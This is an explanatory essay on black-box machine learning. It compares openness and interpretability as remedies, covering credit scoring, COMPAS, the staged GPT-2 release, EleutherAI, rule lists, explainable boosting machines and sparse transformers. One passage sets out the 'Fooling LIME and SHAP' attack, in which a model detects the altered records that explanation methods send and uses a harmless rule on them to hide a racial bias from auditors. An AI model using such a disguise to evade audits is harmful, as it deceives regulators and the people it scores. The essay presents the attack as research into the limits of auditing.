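# Open-source and interpretability research as a response to black-box machine learning

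## What makes a model a black box, and the two proposed remedies

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Banks use the resulting models to score borrowers, employers use them to rank candidates, and large language models write text and code. A model is a black box when outsiders cannot follow how it turns an input into an output, because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex, or both. Researchers and campaigners have proposed two remedies, openness and interpretability. Openness means publishing the model, sometimes with its code and data. Interpretability means using models that a person can read, or studying complex ones until somebody can explain how they work. Supporters hope that the two together will hold people accountable for the models they make and use. Critics object that people can also misuse what a company publishes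 for inspection.

### What there is to see

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its weights. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. Its training data are records of past loans, each with some facts about the borrower and a note of whether the money came back. Training is a procedure that adjusts the weights, step by step, until the formula's outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can manage. An invented example of the result:

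score = 600 − 40 × (missed payments) + 5 × (years at current address)

An applicant with two missed payments and six years at her address scores 600 − 80 + 30 = 550. If the lender requires 560, it turns her down, and she can see why, because one fewer missed payment would have given her 590. She can also see that a single payment wrongly recorded as missed would have been enough to lose her the loan.

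A language model comes out of the same kind of procedure. It is trained on text to predict what comes next, and it can have billions of weights. Anyone who has the weights can carry out the arithmetic and get the same output. But no single weight corresponds to a recognisable factor like "missed payments" in the lender's formula, and a list of several billion multiplications is not a reason that anyone could dispute. Reading the program code does not help much either, because the code is fairly short and general, and the behaviour is determined by the weights, which were learned from the data. The term "open source" comes from ordinary software, where the code does determine what the program does, so it fits language models less well.

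### Secrecy, skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell, a researcher on technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. Companies and states keep some models secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read code or a statistical model, even when it is public. And some models work in ways that do not match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot explain a given output. Because of this complexity, an engineer at the company that trained a large network may not understand it better than an outside researcher does, despite having better access.

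The law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) gives the fullest account of secrecy in *The Black Box Society*. He uses "black box" to mean both a recorder, like the one in an aeroplane, and a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. He argues that people face both, because firms record more and more about them while disclosing less and less about how they use the records, and he compares this to a one-way mirror. Firms keep their systems hidden through what he calls real secrecy (locks and passwords), legal secrecy (duties of confidence and trade secrets), and obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages of documents.

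His recurring example is credit scoring. Fair, Isaac & Co., now FICO, devised a credit score in 1956 and sold it to lenders as a predictor of default. Scores run from 300 to 850. According to *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014), borrowers can learn their scores but not the method, which the scorers guard as a trade secret, so nobody can test the industry's claim that errors and oddities even out once the system has enough information about a person. The paper also cites a complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission brought in 2008 over a credit card company whose behavioural scoring factored in card payments for marriage counselling, therapy and tyre repair. It is uncertain how much a bad score costs. Pasquale writes of tens of thousands of dollars in *The Credit Scoring Conundrum* and hundreds of thousands in his book.

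Secrecy and complexity can occur separately, which gives four cases.

| | Simple enough for a person to follow | Too complex to follow |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | A points score printed with its rules, like the invented loan formula | An open-weight language model, such as GPT-NeoX-20B, whose weights anyone can download |
| **Secret** | A consumer credit score, such as FICO's | A closed language model, such as GPT-3, which its maker OpenAI offered through a platform of its own |

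FICO's place in the table is a presumption, because its formula is secret, so outsiders can't tell how complicated it is. The same is true of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict reoffending.

Openness moves a model from the lower row of the table to the upper one. For a simple score, that may be enough, because a rejected applicant can check the published formula. Publishing a language model's weights, however, gives readers several billion numbers without explaining how they produce an output. Interpretability concerns the table's columns, and there are two ways to pursue it. One is to choose a simple model from the start, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions. The other is interpretability research, the study of how trained models, especially neural networks, compute their outputs. Neither prevents secrecy, since a company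 could understand its own model perfectly and tell no one. Openness also comes in degrees, from releasing only the weights to releasing the code and data as well, but the table combines these into a single row.

The table has no row or column for lack of skill, Burrell's second source of opacity. A readable model takes less skill to understand, and a published one lets a journalist or hired expert examine it on another person's behalf. Most people will still depend on someone else to examine the model for them.

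In what Pasquale calls obfuscation, complexity is a tactic. He notes that financiers have responded to disclosure rules by making transactions more complicated, so the public received more documents but understood no more than before. He wants regulators to limit complexity outright where it brings no substantial gain in efficiency. He sees transparency as an "interim step on the road to intelligibility", and he uses "opacity" only for incomprehensibility that somebody could remedy. His book is about banks and search engines, and it does not address whether the complexity of a large neural network is of that kind.

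### From inspection to remedy

Supporters of openness and interpretability usually want them to produce accountability, a word people apply to almost any decent conduct by the powerful. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which others can call an actor to account. A company that publishes its models may earn praise for the virtue without being subject to any such mechanism.

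The argument about black boxes concerns accountability as a mechanism, which Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be fines, criminal penalties or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can only expose and recommend still counts if a parliament can act on the findings. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information. In machine learning, the actor is the company or agency that built or used the model, since the model itself has no conduct to justify.

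With that definition the argument for inspection takes the form of a chain.

1. People outside the company can see the model.
2. Some of them can understand it.
3. With that understanding they find faults in the model, its data or its use.
4. They, or a body that listens to them, can make the company put the faults right.

The loan applicant goes through all four steps. She reads the formula, works out her score, notices that the lender has wrongly recorded a payment as missed, and complains to someone with power over the lender. If any step fails, she still doesn't get the loan. If the formula is secret, she never learns which record to dispute. If it is a neural network, she may have the weights and still not understand her score. If no law obliges the lender to answer, she has nowhere to take a valid complaint.

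Pasquale warns that faulty data and defective models cannot be corrected while they remain hidden. Making them visible is therefore necessary for correction but does not ensure it. Citron and Pasquale try to close this gap through law, asking that regulators be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and that individuals get a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on a mistaken score. Bovens argues that open government and freedom of information are important prerequisites of accountability but are not enough to achieve it, because publishing something to the world at large does not put it before a particular forum with a duty to examine it.

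Outsiders can also find some faults in a closed model by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs. The case for opening models therefore depends on how many serious faults this testing misses and whether people with fuller access find them.

### The objection

The second chain also starts with publication. Once a company posts a model or a finding about how it works, the material is available to everyone, including people who mean harm. Some of them have the skill to use it or to alter it by further training, and they then do damage that would have been harder or impossible without it. The company cannot take the material back. If it discovers a danger in a model, it can change or switch off the model on its own servers, but not the copies on other people's machines.

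Simple models have a version of this problem too. Pasquale concedes that some secrecy is justified, since a terrorist who knows exactly what security agents look for can avoid showing it. A borrower who knows the loan formula might likewise arrange to appear creditworthy. Publishing a language model raises a further concern, because the model is itself a tool that someone can misuse.

OpenAI acted on that worry in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version. It said it feared that people would use large models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the site of the teaching and research group fast.ai, observed that OpenAI's case depended entirely on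 scale, yet the company had apparently not specified how much scale it meant. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported the company and disputed the near-universal belief that access to AI is good in itself.

The episode stood out because AI researchers normally shared their models and code. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the research community between 2019 and 2021, describes such sharing as routine and expected. OpenAI then departed from the custom twice, first by releasing the larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and then by letting researchers and developers use the next model, GPT-3, only through a platform. Staging makes sense if release is irreversible, because a company that waits can still publish later, but it also delays outside scrutiny.

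### Who first argued for openness

Bill Hibbard's *Open Source AI* (2008), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argued for open design before any of these models existed. It concerned machines much more intelligent than people. Hibbard reasoned that their designers would in effect be agents for all of humanity, whether or not the law recognised it, and that agents with so much at stake would be strongly tempted to serve themselves. Transparency is the usual guard against corrupt agents, so he wanted the designs made public. He also argued that if no one can prove a design will stay friendly to humans, the next best thing is to have as many people as possible look for flaws in it. Even a proof would need many readers, since proofs often contain errors. Finally, he thought an open design would set a cooperative tone for the political debate he expected.

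Hibbard acknowledged that open designs might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AI, but he argued that benign and competent developers, backed by the resources of democratic governments, would outcompete them. He expected progress to be gradual enough to give the public time to react. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose secrets humanity has arguably done well to keep. He argued that an elite with nuclear weapons has reasons not to use them, whereas an elite with a powerful AI would gain by using it selfishly. His evidence, which he called anecdotal, was his experience with open-source visualization software.

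By 2016 his answer had shifted. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the essay *Should AI Be Open?*, Hibbard argued that early human-level systems would need so much computing power that their owners could hardly hide them, and that governments, pressed by public opinion, could find and stop the secret ones. He modeled this public pressure on the anger of Volkswagen owners when they learned that trade secrecy had let the company misdescribe its emissions software. But Hibbard's "many minds" were to search a design that people could read, and a neural network needs interpretability research before they can do that.

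EleutherAI put openness into practice for language models. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in July 2020 as an online chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and it went on to release a series of models. One of them, GPT-NeoX-20B, was the largest open-source language model when it was released in early 2022. Stella Biderman said in a statement to the US Senate that the founders acted because OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the capabilities, limitations and biases of such models. EleutherAI's main aim was to give independent researchers models to study, rather than to restrain AI's makers, as Hibbard wanted to do.

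*Why Release a Large Language Model* gives EleutherAI's reasons. The group argued that important safety research, especially interpretability work, requires access to the model itself, and that some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. It also held that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. Well-funded actors would soon have their own, and OpenAI had estimated its lead at about six months at best. The 99% figure is an opinion, not a measurement, but the claim is an early form of the argument from marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. EleutherAI applied this argument only to models of a scale that already existed. It would have withheld a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because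 no one could know what such a system might be able to do.

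## Using models that people can read in place of black boxes

EleutherAI gave researchers a language model they could study but not simply read. Cynthia Rudin favours readable models wherever they would work. Her paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses fields such as parole, bail, medicine and credit, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone. Organisations in these fields often keep a black box and add a post hoc explanation, which uses a second method to account for the model's output after the fact. Rudin objects that these explanations are often unreliable and that the black box is usually unnecessary, because an interpretable model would predict about as well.

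Rudin gives no strict definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. For a table of data about borrowers or defendants, she usually means a model with few terms, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In other cases she would accept a looser constraint, such as requiring that the output never falls when a particular input rises.

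### Why an explanation can misstate its model

A post hoc explanation is usually a simpler model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, a lender could use the explanation instead. So an explanation of a truly complex model must differ from it in some cases. Rudin describes an explanation that agrees with its model 90% of the time. One loan applicant in ten would then get an explanation that does not fit their case, without being told that it doesn't.

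An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history alone, and both are correlated with race in the data. A second model that predicts from race could reproduce many of the same outputs, but it would suggest that a defendant was rated dangerous because he is black, when the original model never used his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS reoffending scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. In her view, the scores may depend on race only through age and criminal history. COMPAS could still be unfair in that case, since a score can burden one group heavily without using race as an input, but a critic who wants to change the score needs to know which input is responsible.

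The argument from imitation does not apply to counterfactual explanations, such as a lender telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. Such an explanation can be exactly true of a black box, because the lender can run the model again with the smaller debt and check the result. Rudin's complaint is that counterfactuals do not help anyone combine the score with facts outside the database. COMPAS scores, for example, do not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that themselves, and many may not know that it is left out. They could learn this from a list of the model's inputs, but not from a counterfactual about one defendant.

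### Tests of LIME, SHAP and saliency maps

Researchers have tested this criticism on the methods in common use. LIME and SHAP, the best-known ones for tables, explain a single output of any model and require only query-only access, meaning the ability to send inputs and see outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the black box on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. It looks for the formula g that minimises

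Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, the sum runs over the altered copies x′, the weight π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original record, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. The coefficients of g are the explanation. SHAP makes its copies by replacing some of the record's entries with typical values from other records. It takes its weights from game theory, so that the entries' contributions add up to the difference between the output for this record and the average output.

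Both methods therefore depend on how the black box treats records that do not belong to anybody. A randomly altered record might describe a 19-year-old who has lived at the same address for 25 years. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They trained a detector, a random forest of 100 decision trees, to tell real records from altered ones, and then built a model with a switch in it:

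- if the record looks real, decide by race or sex alone
- if it looks altered, decide by some harmless feature

The model discriminates as completely as a model can on real people's records. But the explanation methods mostly query it with altered records, so they mostly detect the harmless rule it uses for those. The team tested this on data about 6,172 defendants whom COMPAS had scored, crime figures for 1,994 American communities, and data about 1,000 German loan applicants.

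| Data | LIME: protected attribute displaced from first place | SHAP: the same | Disguised model still decides as the biased one did (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% of test records | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the LIME version, the disguised model made the same prediction as the biased one on every test record. For one defendant, the LIME coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the coefficient for a meaningless feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. When the harmless rule combined two features instead of one, the attack pushed race out of first place in only 67% of cases on the COMPAS data and 71% on the communities data. A disguise built against LIME also failed against SHAP.

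Slack and colleagues test a case of fraud, in which a model's owner wants to hide a bias from regulators who can query the model but not read it. The experiment shows that regulators cannot clear a model based on LIME and SHAP explanations alone, but it does not show that these methods mislead people about honestly built models. An inspector who could read the program would have found the switch quickly.

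*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) later tested SHAP and LIME on models that were not built to mislead, using collections of models with about the same accuracy. On Californian house prices, both methods failed a test of faithfulness to the model 6% of the time. On wine ratings, SHAP failed it 26% of the time and LIME 20%. The reliability of an explanation therefore depends on the data, and a user who has only the explanation cannot tell how reliable it is.

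*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a further limit on methods that are complete (the contributions add up to the output's difference from a baseline) and linear (the contributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their contributions). SHAP is both. For any contribution such a method might report, there are models that behave quite differently near the applicant's record but produce that same contribution. If SHAP credits her income with +0.2, a small rise in income would improve her score under one such model and lower it under another. From the number alone, she can only guess whether earning more would help, yet advice on how to improve is one of the main things applicants want from an explanation.

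Recent experiments on language models also cast doubt on these methods, though one result favours them. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to rank 116 features of a language model's internal activity, then altered the features directly to measure their effects. The importance ranking had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, and SHAP's indication of whether a feature pushed the output up or down had no detectable relation to the measured direction. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on 100 texts and a model with 0.8 billion parameters. The words they picked out mattered more to the output than words picked at random or by deleting one at a time. However, the methods' measured quality fell when the researchers replaced words with placeholders instead of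 removing them (from 0.658 to 0.584 for SHAP on one task), presumably because texts full of placeholders are unlike the model's normal input. Slack and his co-authors had exploited the same weakness to unusual inputs.

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the output. It shows where those pixels are, but not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces two maps for one photograph of a husky, one meant to explain why a network might label it a husky and the other why it might label it a flute. The two maps look almost the same.

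In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrew the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that describes what the network learned should change greatly. In a second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It could memorise those labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

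Simple gradient maps, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed while the researchers destroyed the network. Other methods fell in between. With integrated gradients, for example, the bird in the picture was still visible after many layers of weights had gone, but the signs of the pixel values no longer had any relation to the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. People find these maps convincing because the outline falls on the object, but it would fall there whatever the network had learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed.

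Post hoc explanations can still be useful despite these results. An engineer looking for faults can use a hint that is right most of the time, because she can test it. A defendant or borrower who wants to dispute a single decision usually can't test the explanation, so its error rate matters a great deal to them.

### A recidivism model with three rules

Rudin's main example of an alternative is a rule list, a series of if-then statements that one reads from the top until one of them applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, with Rudin among them, wrote a program called CORELS that finds the best such list for a given set of records. "Best" means that the list has the lowest value of

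R = (share of training records it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. The researchers mostly set it to 0.005 for this problem, so the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least half a percentage point. That is about 31 people in their 6,217 training records.

The difficulty is the number of possible lists. The data provided about 122 candidate conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". These can form about 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and about 25 billion lists of five. CORELS uses a method called branch and bound to avoid examining them all.

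1. Start from an empty list and extend it one rule at a time. Each rule predicts whatever happened to most of the training records that it catches.
2. Keep a note of the lowest R that any complete list has achieved so far.
3. For each partial list, count only the mistakes on records that its rules have already caught, and add the price of those rules. Every longer list that begins the same way repeats those mistakes and pays for those rules, so its R cannot be lower than this figure.
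4. If the figure is no better than the best R so far, drop the partial list and everything that begins with it.
5. Stop when nothing is left. The best list on record is then provably the best there is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best R so far is 0.350 and a partial list of two rules already misclassifies 34.5% of all records. Its figure is 0.345 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.355, which is higher than 0.350, so the program can discard it and the millions of longer lists that begin with it, without examining those lists. Older methods add rules greedily, one at a time, and don't show how far the result is from the best list. If a list from CORELS predicts badly, the cause is the data or the choice to use rule lists, not the search.

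The published list predicts whether a person in Broward County, Florida, will face a new criminal charge within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Rule 1 does not apply to a hypothetical defendant, a woman of 23 with two prior offences. Rule 2 does, so the list predicts a new charge and the later rules are not used. Because anyone can read the list, her lawyer can see that the prediction depends on her age and her two offences, and that it would have been "no" if she were 24 or if one of the offences were on her record by mistake. The lawyer for a man of 19 with a clean record can raise a more serious objection, that the list predicts a new charge from his client's age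 and sex alone. He may well persuade a judge that this is no reason to keep someone in jail.

To measure accuracy, Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the 6,907 records for testing. The resulting lists, which resemble the published one but have slightly different age bands, classified an average of 66.5% of the test records correctly, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. COMPAS averaged 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, when the researchers counted a medium or high score as a prediction of yes. Logistic regression, random forests and five other standard methods were about as accurate, with no statistically significant differences. A list that used only age and prior offences was also about as accurate as COMPAS, and Dressel and Farid later got a similar result from a formula with the same two inputs.

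None of these models predicts well. About 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge, so always predicting "no" would be right 54% of the time. The comparison still counts against COMPAS, because COMPAS needs answers to more than 130 questions. If 1% of the answers are wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake.

The rule lists have the same racial disparity that ProPublica found in COMPAS. Both wrongly predict a new charge much more often for black defendants than for white ones. Because the lists use so few inputs, Angelino and colleagues could suggest a reason. Black defendants in these data were younger than white defendants and had more recorded crimes, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Readability did not remove the disparity, but it changed the dispute from what a hidden formula contains to whether a court should count age and past offences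 in this way, which people without training in statistics can debate.

### Adding up curves

Rule lists are crude. They place people in a handful of groups and give everyone in a group the same answer. The explainable boosting machine is a readable model with finer gradations. It belongs to the additive models, which give each input its own separate contribution and add the contributions up. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the formula is

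log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The left side is the log-odds, a way of writing a probability so that adding effects never takes it below 0 or above 1. β₀ is a starting value. Each fⱼ is a curve, of any shape, that gives the contribution of one input. The loan formula in the previous section added five points for every extra year at an address, but here the curve might rise for the first three years and then stay flat. The terms fⱼₖ cover a limited number of input pairs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

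Training builds the curves from very small decision trees. It fits a small tree to one input to slightly reduce the remaining error, then moves on to the next input, cycling through all the inputs thousands of times. Each tree uses only one input, so adding up all the trees for "missed payments" gives a single curve. Ordinary boosted trees, which many firms use on tabular data, mix several inputs in each tree, so they can't be separated into one curve per input in this way.

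The loan applicant with two missed payments and six years at her address might get the following sum. All the numbers are invented.

| Term | Her value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | +1.2 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −0.9 |
| Years at address | 6 | +0.3 |
| Income | $30,000 | +0.1 |
| Missed payments and income together | 2, $30,000 | −0.1 |
| Total | | +0.6 |

A total of 0.6 means a repayment probability of 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%. If the lender requires 70%, it turns her down. Suppose instead that she had one missed payment, for which the curve gives −0.4 and the joint term is 0. The total is then 1.2, the probability is about 77%, and she gets the loan.

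This looks like the output of SHAP, which also assigns each input a number, but here the lender calculated the probability by adding these numbers, so they cannot misstate the model. Each curve also shows what any other value of that input would have contributed. However, a model with forty inputs has forty curves and perhaps some pair terms, far more than the seven or so things that people can keep in mind. People can read the model one line at a time, which suits an applicant with a question about her own case better than an auditor who wants to understand the whole model. Correlated inputs make the curves harder to interpret, because the fitting procedure may split one real effect between two curves more or less arbitrarily.

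### Why a simple model might be as accurate

That a short list did as well as everything else on one set of Florida records might be luck. Rudin offers a general reason to expect more such cases, which she calls the Rashomon set argument. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models whose loss, meaning their average error, is within some margin ε of the best:

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of a model f, and f* is the model with the lowest loss. She uses the accuracy of boosted decision trees as her reference for the best accuracy.

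The best model can be pictured as a wiggly line on a chart, with a band of width ε around it. Only lines with nearly the same wiggles fit inside a narrow band, but many different lines fit inside a wide one, and one of them may well be straight. When models make predictions from records about people, the band is often wide because the records leave out much of what decides the outcome, such as whether a defendant will find work next spring. The finer details of a complicated model then fit mostly chance, and a model without them loses little accuracy. One sign of a wide band is that very different methods score about the same, as they did on the Florida data.

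Rudin qualifies the inference with "probably" and "if this theory holds", and it can fail. A Rashomon set can be large without being varied. For example, one can reorder the units inside a neural network in an enormous number of ways without changing its outputs, and the set then contains many copies of the same complicated function. Rudin therefore requires models with diverse predictions. The band can also be too narrow to include a simple model. Whether a photograph shows a husky depends almost entirely on the photograph, so a good model makes few errors, a crude one makes many, and no short rule about individual pixels comes close. The tolerable margin also depends on the application. A loss of one percentage point is tiny beside the noise in reoffending data, but it may matter to a bank with a million loans. Even when a simple model exists, it may be hard to find, because the search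 for the best one is computationally hard in the worst case, which is why researchers needed a program like CORELS.

A drawback of a large Rashomon set is that models with equally good overall results may still disagree about a particular person, and someone has to pick one. The published list predicts a new charge for the 23-year-old woman with two prior offences. In the ten accuracy runs, the most common type of list set the second rule's upper age limit at 22 and would have predicted no new charge. The accuracy figures give no reason to prefer either prediction. Her outcome depends on which records went into the training set and where someone drew the age bands, which she can at least find out when the model is a rule list.

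The same multiplicity is a problem for explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, holds that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if income and rent carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely mainly on income and another, equally good, mainly on rent. A faithful ranking would put a different input first for each model, so it would not be stable. Using the same order for both would be wrong about one of them, and leaving the two inputs unordered would make the ranking incomplete. An explanation that gives income as the main reason for a refusal might therefore have given rent if the lender had retrained its model on the same data.

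### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She limits the claim mostly to tables in which each column stands for something a person would recognise. Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results let the team correct errors in the data, which helped much more than the choice of method. In a 2018 competition, FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on those data. She worked on the grid project, the competition entry and CORELS, all cases in which experts in readable models put great effort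 into making them work. She admits that many organisations have no analysts who could do the same.

Methods for tabular data have also improved since then. TabArena (2025), a benchmark meant to be updated over time, used about 25 million runs to compare 16 kinds of model on 51 data sets, chosen from 1,053 to represent real problems. Boosted trees had been the leading method for years, but recent neural networks such as TabM and RealMLP performed as well or better, and so did foundation models on the smaller data sets. A foundation model for tables is a network already trained on many other tables. TabPFN, the best-known family, was trained on artificial tables and makes predictions for a new table without the usual training on it. Its output for one borrower depends on the network's weights and all the other borrowers' records at once, so a person would find its predictions even harder to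 trace than those of boosted trees.

TabArena's main finding bears on Rudin's claim indirectly, because it compares black boxes with each other and does not measure how far a rule list falls behind them. Rudin defined a good model as one that comes close to boosted trees. If another method now beats boosted trees, a readable model that came close in 2018 may no longer be close enough to the best. The gap will vary from one dataset to the next. On the Florida records, a better method would probably gain little, since seven standard methods, the rule lists and COMPAS all reached about the same accuracy.

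Rudin would also object to comparing methods on a benchmark, because a benchmark keeps the data fixed. She argues that in real work, analysts read a model, notice problems in the data, fix them and train again, so interpretability raises accuracy over several rounds. Her own experience supports this, but a benchmark of fixed tables cannot test it. Her argument concerns the people who build a model, however, and a defendant who receives a score has no say in whether they went through those rounds.

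Both of the policies she proposes would compare black boxes with interpretable models case by case. The stronger would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. The weaker policy seems more useful as a first step, because general benchmarks do not supply that figure and the party that has the data would have to produce it. An organisation could still comply by making a half-hearted attempt at an interpretable model, but critics could then challenge the attempt. The stronger policy would threaten companies that charge for each prediction, since few customers would pay to use a model made of three rules that they can read for free.

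### Language models built to be readable

No short list of rules can write a letter or a computer program. When the input is a picture or text, the only option is a neural network, so the question is whether researchers can build one that people can partly follow. Rudin describes an image-labeling network to which her colleagues added a final layer. The layer compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow, and bases the label on a weighted sum of the similarities. The explanation is therefore not post hoc, since the similarities it cites are the ones that determine the label. The network was about as accurate as it was without the extra layer. However, the similarity scores still come from an ordinary network that nobody can read.

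For language, OpenAI researchers took a more thorough approach in November 2025. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) that the team trained with most of their weights forced to zero. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and the same weight can contribute to many unrelated tasks. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit in a sparse model takes input from only a few others, and a person has some hope of tracing what it does.

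To test whether sparsity helped, the researchers chose simple tasks and looked for the circuit behind each, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself. They found each circuit by pruning, or removing as much of the network as possible while it could still do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text about equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. This check addresses the flaw that Adebayo's group had found in some saliency maps, which looked right whether or not they had anything to do with the network. Because the circuit is both sufficient and necessary, it is part of how the network does the task.

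*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined individual weights in a sparse model trained on computer code, a pair of models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model from EleutherAI. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. Weights that are zero need no explanation, so for much of a sparse network one could in principle write down what each number does, as with the "40" in the loan formula.

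*Individual Parameters* describes the sparse models as keeping only some of the ability to model language, and the comparison of circuits at equal performance leaves out how much more computing a sparse model needs to reach that performance. The comparison is also small in scale. Its dense model, Pythia-70m, has 70 million parameters, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which was already modest beside the commercial models of its time, has nearly 300 times as many. The tasks with small circuits are also simple. A reader who can trace one of those circuits can't yet trace how a model decides whether to recommend a loan, and the circuits for such behaviour might be too large to read even if they were 16 times smaller than in a dense model.

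The OpenAI team also tried to connect the two kinds of network. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with simple "bridges" that convert the internal state of one into that of the other at each layer, so that a computation can start in either model and finish in the other. If this works well enough, people could read the sparse model to understand a dense model that is in use. Rudin's original objection would still apply, because a sparse model that is not identical to the dense one must differ from it somewhere, and someone would have to measure how often.

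Concept-based language models, such as Steerling from Guide Labs, are designed to represent what they have computed as amounts of named concepts, such as "legal language" or "politeness", before they choose the next word. A reader can then look up which concepts contributed to a word, and an operator can turn one down and see what changes. This resembles the explainable boosting machine, with concepts in place of income and missed payments. However, an applicant knows what a missed payment is, whereas a concept is computed by a large network and its name may describe it poorly. The model also needs a separate part to handle whatever the named concepts do not cover, and the more the output depends on that part, the less the named concepts explain. The test for such a model is therefore the one that Adebayo's group and the OpenAI researchers applied, which is to alter the part that supposedly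 matters and check that the output changes as the explanation predicts.

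## What each level of openness lets an outsider check

A researcher needs a model's weights to alter part of it and see whether its output changes, but the makers of many leading language models keep their weights private. Levels of openness range from letting people send questions to a model, through releasing its weights, to publishing the text it learned from. This order is only rough because each item is a separate decision. A company could publish its training data and keep its weights private, for instance.

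### Six rungs

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend "approve" or "refuse". A consumer group suspects that mentioning a career break makes the model more likely to recommend "refuse".

With query-only access, the group can send pairs of letters that are identical except for the sentence about the break, and count the refusals. If that sentence raises refusals from 20% to 30% over thousands of pairs, the group has found a fault without knowing how the model works inside. Queries are much worse at showing that a fault is absent. When n random tests turn up no bad answer, the true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. So after 3,000 letters with no bad answer, the rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, and the result covers only the kinds of letter that the group thought of sending.

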